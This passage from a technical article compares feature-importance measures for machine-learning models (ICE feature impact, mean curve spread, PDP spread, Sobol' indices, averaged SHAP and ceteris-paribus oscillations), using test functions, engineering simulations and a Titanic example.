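| Averaged SHAP, Palar and colleagues | 0.552 | 1.750 | 0.750 |
| Averaged SHAP, exact | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| ICE feature impact, even grid | 0.12 | 2.89 | 1.44 |

The mean curve spread corrects the PDP's ranking, which put x1 first. Because all the curves for x1 and x2 are straight, it agrees with ICE feature impact for those two features, apart from small differences due to the finite grid. The two measures differ for x3, whose curves are flat with one jump in the middle. A jump of height H puts half of the predictions at each extreme, so the spread is H/2. A straight line that climbs by the same H has most of its predictions in between, so its spread is 0.29·H. On an even grid, ICE feature impact is 0.29·H for both shapes. The jumps for x3 have an average height of 5, so its mean curve spread is 2.5 and its ICE feature impact is 1.44.

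Curves that turn have the opposite effect, as another of Palar and colleagues' test cases shows. The Friedman function is a standard benchmark with five features, each between 0 and 1:

y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 − 5·x5

They did not calculate slopes, but the formula makes it easy to do so.

| Feature | Mean absolute slope | ICE feature impact | Mean curve spread | Total Sobol' index |
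|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 2.89 | 2.415 | 0.272 |
| x2 | 10 | 2.89 | 2.422 | 0.271 |
| x3 | 10 | 2.89 | 1.509 | 0.091 |
| x4 | 10 | 2.89 | 2.908 | 0.348 |
| x5 | 5 | 1.44 | 1.454 | 0.086 |

ICE feature impact doesn't distinguish between the first four features. The curve for x4 rises by 10. The curve for x3 falls by 5 and rises by 5, so it also moves by 10 in total over the same range. The curves for x1 rise when x2 is small but rise and fall back when x2 is large, and their total movement averages exactly 10. The spread ranks x3 far below x4 because the predictions along x3's curve differ by at most 5.

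The slopes correctly show that a small change in x3 moves the prediction as much, on average, as an equally small change in x4. But the spread is better for finding which feature accounts for more of the differences between predictions, since x4 is responsible for nearly four times as much variance as x3.

Random noise also affects the two measures differently. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 10, the grid has a value every 0.1, and a curve is flat except for independent noise at each point with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spread is 0.1. The mean absolute slope is about 1.1, which gives an ICE feature impact of 3.3, and halving the grid spacing would double that impact. Noise still gives an irrelevant feature a spread above zero, but a finer grid doesn't increase it.

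### Sobol' indices and averaged SHAP

For independent features, the total Sobol' index is the average variance along the ICE curves as a share of the output's total variance V. The average of a squared quantity is its mean squared plus its variance, so two of Palar and colleagues' numbers are enough to calculate it:

total Sobol' index = (mean curve spread² + variance of the curve spreads) / V

For x2, every curve has the same spread, and the exact calculation of the Sobol' index is 2.887² / 8.35, or 0.998. For x3, it is (2.5² + 1.443²) / 8.35, which is also 0.998. The two features therefore tie on the Sobol' index, and the mean curve spread ranks x2 higher only because it leaves out how much the spread varies between the curves for x3. Palar and colleagues call the rankings different but complementary. Readers can calculate the Sobol' index from the formula if they are given V and the mean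 and standard deviation of the curve spreads.

An analyst who only wants the index can estimate it with fewer predictions than ICE curves require. A standard simulation method estimates the indices for all d features from N·(d + 2) predictions, which is 50,000 for three features and N = 10,000. Drawing 10,000 ICE curves for each of the three features on a grid of 20 values takes 600,000.

Averaged SHAP is the mean absolute SHAP value over all observations. Palar and colleagues report 0.552, 1.750 and 0.750 for the three features, but these figures do not match the definition. Changing x2 has no effect on average over x3, and changing x3 has none on average over x2. Their effect comes only from their interaction, which moves the output up or down by 5·|x2|. SHAP splits this equally, so each feature's SHAP value has size 2.5·|x2|. Since |x2| averages 0.5, both features should score 1.25. The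 SHAP value of x1 is 0.2·x1, which averages 0.10 in size. Palar and colleagues' figure for the interaction between x2 and x3, 1.246, agrees with this calculation. The error doesn't affect their main point, because x1 comes last either way, but it makes x2 look more than twice as important as x3 when their scores should be equal.

### When the PDP and the curves disagree

In both test functions, the mean curve spread is at least as large as the standard deviation of the PDP. Palar and colleagues prove that this must be so for several kinds of model:

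- If the model is a sum, g(feature) + h(other features), the two measures are equal.
- If it is a product, g(feature) × h(other features), the mean curve spread is at least as large, and the two are equal when h is never negative.
- If it is a finite sum of such products, which includes every polynomial, the mean curve spread is again at least as large.

They leave more complex models, such as neural networks with several hidden layers, as a conjecture. A short argument settles it for any model. The PDP's variance is its covariance with itself. Since the PDP is the average of the ICE curves, this equals the average covariance between each curve and the PDP. Each of those covariances is a correlation, ρᵢ, times the spread of the curve times the spread of the PDP. Dividing through by the spread of the PDP gives

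spread of the PDP = (1/n) × Σᵢ ρᵢ × (spread of curve i)

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the right-hand side can't exceed the mean curve spread. If the PDP is flat, its spread is zero, so the limit still holds. For A, B and C, the correlations with the PDP are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.87, and the formula gives (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 1.73) / 3 = 0.67, which is the spread of their PDP. The argument applies to any set of curves on the same grid, including those from random forests.

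Palar and colleagues suggest using the comparison to test for interactions. A mean curve spread above the PDP's spread proves that the feature interacts with another, but equal spreads don't rule out an interaction. The paper says they do, which contradicts its own result for products. If y = x1·x2 and both features lie between 0 and 1, the curves for x1 have slopes anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on x2. All of them rise in a straight line, so nothing cancels when they are averaged, and the two measures are equal at 0.14. The standard deviation of the curve spreads is 0.08, which does show the interaction.

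But that standard deviation can also miss an interaction. In the three-variable function, half of the curves for x2 rise by 10 and half fall by 10, yet the standard deviation is zero because rising and falling lines of the same steepness have the same spread. Yeh and Ngo's heterogeneity measure would detect this interaction. Palar and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and advise looking at the curves or their slopes.

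As a numerical remedy, they also propose correlating each ICE curve with the PDP and reporting the standard deviation of the correlations. The standard deviation is 0 when all the curves have the same shape as the PDP, since every correlation is then 1, and it is larger when some curves move in the opposite direction from the average. In the Friedman function, it is 0.11 for x1 and x2 and 0 for the features that don't interact.

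The remedy fails for x2 in the three-variable function, where it is most needed. A correlation with a flat line is undefined because its formula divides by the line's standard deviation, which is zero. With a finite sample the PDP is never exactly flat, but its tilt is due to chance. If 5,030 of 10,000 curves rise and 4,970 fall, the PDP has a slope of 0.03, so every rising curve has a correlation of 1 and every falling curve has a correlation of −1. Another sample could tilt the PDP the other way and reverse every sign. Palar and colleagues first reported a standard deviation of 1 for both x2 and x3. In a later version of their paper, they require the PDP to vary by a minimum amount and leave both entries blank.

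A minimum doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose every curve for x2 also contained the wave cos(2π·x2). The opposite slopes would still cancel, so the PDP would be just the wave, with a spread of 0.71. Rising and falling curves would all have a correlation of 0.24 with the PDP and a spread of 2.97. The correlations and the spreads would therefore both have a standard deviation of zero, as if everyone's prediction responded to x2 in the same way.

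Two simpler calculations work in this example. Dividing the spread of the PDP by the mean curve spread gives 0.24. This ratio is 1 only when all the curves that move have the same shape, and it falls to 0 when they cancel completely, so it still works when the PDP is flat. Correlating each curve with the feature's own values, instead of with the PDP, gives 0.97 for the rising curves and −0.97 for the falling ones. The sign shows the direction for each person, though a symmetrical parabola would have a correlation of zero.

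### Wind turbines and aerofoils

Palar and colleagues' two engineering tests are less dramatic than the artificial function. For each, they fitted a polynomial model to the results of computationally demanding simulations and calculated the measures from that model.

The first concerns the sideways bending of a floating wind turbine's tower, with five inputs that describe wind and waves. The model used 2,000 simulations and explained 97% of the variance in another 500. Wind speed came first on the PDP measure, the mean curve spread and averaged SHAP, and wave period and the angle between wind and platform were negligible on all three. The PDP measure and the mean curve spread put wind direction slightly above wave height, but averaged SHAP gave it only about half as much importance as wave height.

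The correlations varied most for the two negligible inputs, at 0.44 and 0.57, compared with 0.06 for wind speed. A correlation does not depend on how far a curve moves, so curves that barely move can still differ strongly in shape. This measure of variation is useful only for features with a substantial spread.

The ICE curves for wave height had two peaks, which were more pronounced at large values of wind direction. An engineer who wants to avoid high loads needs to know where those peaks are, and neither the spread nor the correlation shows this.

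The second test used 6,600 simulations of 510 aerofoils at 13 angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Eight coefficients described the shape, four for the upper surface and four for the lower. The model was fitted to 6,000 of the simulations and explained 99.4% of the variance in drag in the other 600. All the measures ranked the same four inputs highest, the angle of attack and three of the upper-surface coefficients, but the order of the rest differed slightly between measures.

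The ICE curves added more information for the lower surface. Raising its fourth coefficient increased drag at positive angles of attack and decreased it at smaller ones, so its PDP was nearly flat. Its correlations had a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 0.01 for the third upper-surface coefficient. A designer relying on the PDP measure would still identify the main causes of drag but would underrate the fourth lower-surface coefficient.

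These tests are modest evidence for the mean curve spread, which changed the assessment of some minor inputs but left the leading ones in place. Palar and colleagues did not compare it with a slope-based score, and their polynomial models are smooth, so the tests don't show how it handles the jumps of a random forest. Palar and colleagues also assumed that the inputs are independent. But the coefficients describe existing aerofoils, which designers presumably did not draw at random, so some curves may pass through shapes unlike any in the data.

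### Distance from the person's own prediction

The spread compares each prediction with the average of its curve. Biecek and Burzykowski, in *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, compare it with the model's prediction for the person as they are:

oscillation for person i = (1/K) × Σₖ |ŷᵢ[k] − ŷᵢ|

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction at the person's real feature value. The oscillation is the average amount by which the prediction would change if the person had one of the grid values instead. It is 2 for A, 0.67 for B and 1 for C.

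Unlike the spread, the oscillation depends on where the person is on the curve. Suppose everyone's prediction jumps by 1 at a threshold, with 5% of the grid values below it and 95% above. The spread is 0.22 for everyone. The oscillation is 0.05 for people above the threshold, because only 5% of the grid values would change their prediction, and 0.95 for people below it.

Biecek and Burzykowski designed the measure to explain single predictions, and they show how much a feature's importance for one prediction can differ from its overall importance. In the model y = x1·x2, with both features between 0 and 1, the two features matter equally overall. But for an observation with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, changing x1 can raise the prediction from 0 to as high as 1, while changing x2 has no effect because x1 is 0.

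The main example is a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. For Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, the predicted probability is 0.246. On a grid of distinct values, the oscillation is 0.337 for gender, 0.169 for the number of siblings and spouses aboard, 0.167 for age and 0.143 for class. Gender has only two values, and one of them is Henry's own, so the prediction for an otherwise identical woman must differ from his by twice 0.337, which makes it 0.92.

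The number of siblings and spouses ranks second partly because of the grid. Most passengers had none aboard and a few had many, but a grid of distinct values counts the rare high numbers as heavily as zero. When Biecek and Burzykowski weight each value by how many passengers have it, the feature loses relative importance. The exact grid spacing matters much less for a continuous feature such as age, which scores 0.1674 on its distinct values and 0.1677 on an even grid with steps of 0.1 years.

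The oscillation also discards direction. The ICE curve for age shows that the forest would give Henry a lower chance of survival if he were older, but the bar for age in a chart of oscillations would be just as long if his chances rose by the same amount. Biecek and Burzykowski therefore recommend always showing the curves alongside the scores.

An analyst can average the oscillations over all observations to get one score per feature. For the three-variable function, the averages are 0.13 for x1, 3.33 for x2 and 2.5 for x3, the same order as the mean curve spread. Existing software may calculate a similarly named score differently. The R package vivo, described in CRAN's *Variable importance via oscillations*, uses single curves to measure importance for individual predictions but PDPs to measure it globally, so x2's global score would be close to zero.

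### The measures side by side

The table compares these measures with the slope-based ones from earlier sections.

| Measure | Size | Direction | Differences between people | Sensitivity to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE feature impact | Average steepness, counting every rise and fall | None | Don't cancel, but don't show | High, because narrow gaps magnify jumps |
| Signed mean slope | Net steepness | Net direction only | Cancel if the directions are opposite | High, for the same reason |
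| Heterogeneity measure | None | None | Shows that slopes differ, but not for whom | High, for the same reason |
| Standard deviation of the PDP | Movement of the average curve | None | Cancel if the directions are opposite | Moderate, because it depends on where the grid values are concentrated |
| Mean curve spread | Movement of a typical curve | None | Its companion standard deviation shows differences in size but misses reversals | Moderate, for the same reason |
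| Average oscillation | Typical change from the real prediction | None | Visible only before averaging | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Total Sobol' index | Share of the output's variance | None | Included, but not shown separately | No fixed grid, but it depends on the assumed distribution |
| Averaged SHAP | Average contribution to a prediction | Visible only before averaging | Visible only before averaging | No grid, but it depends on the comparison data |
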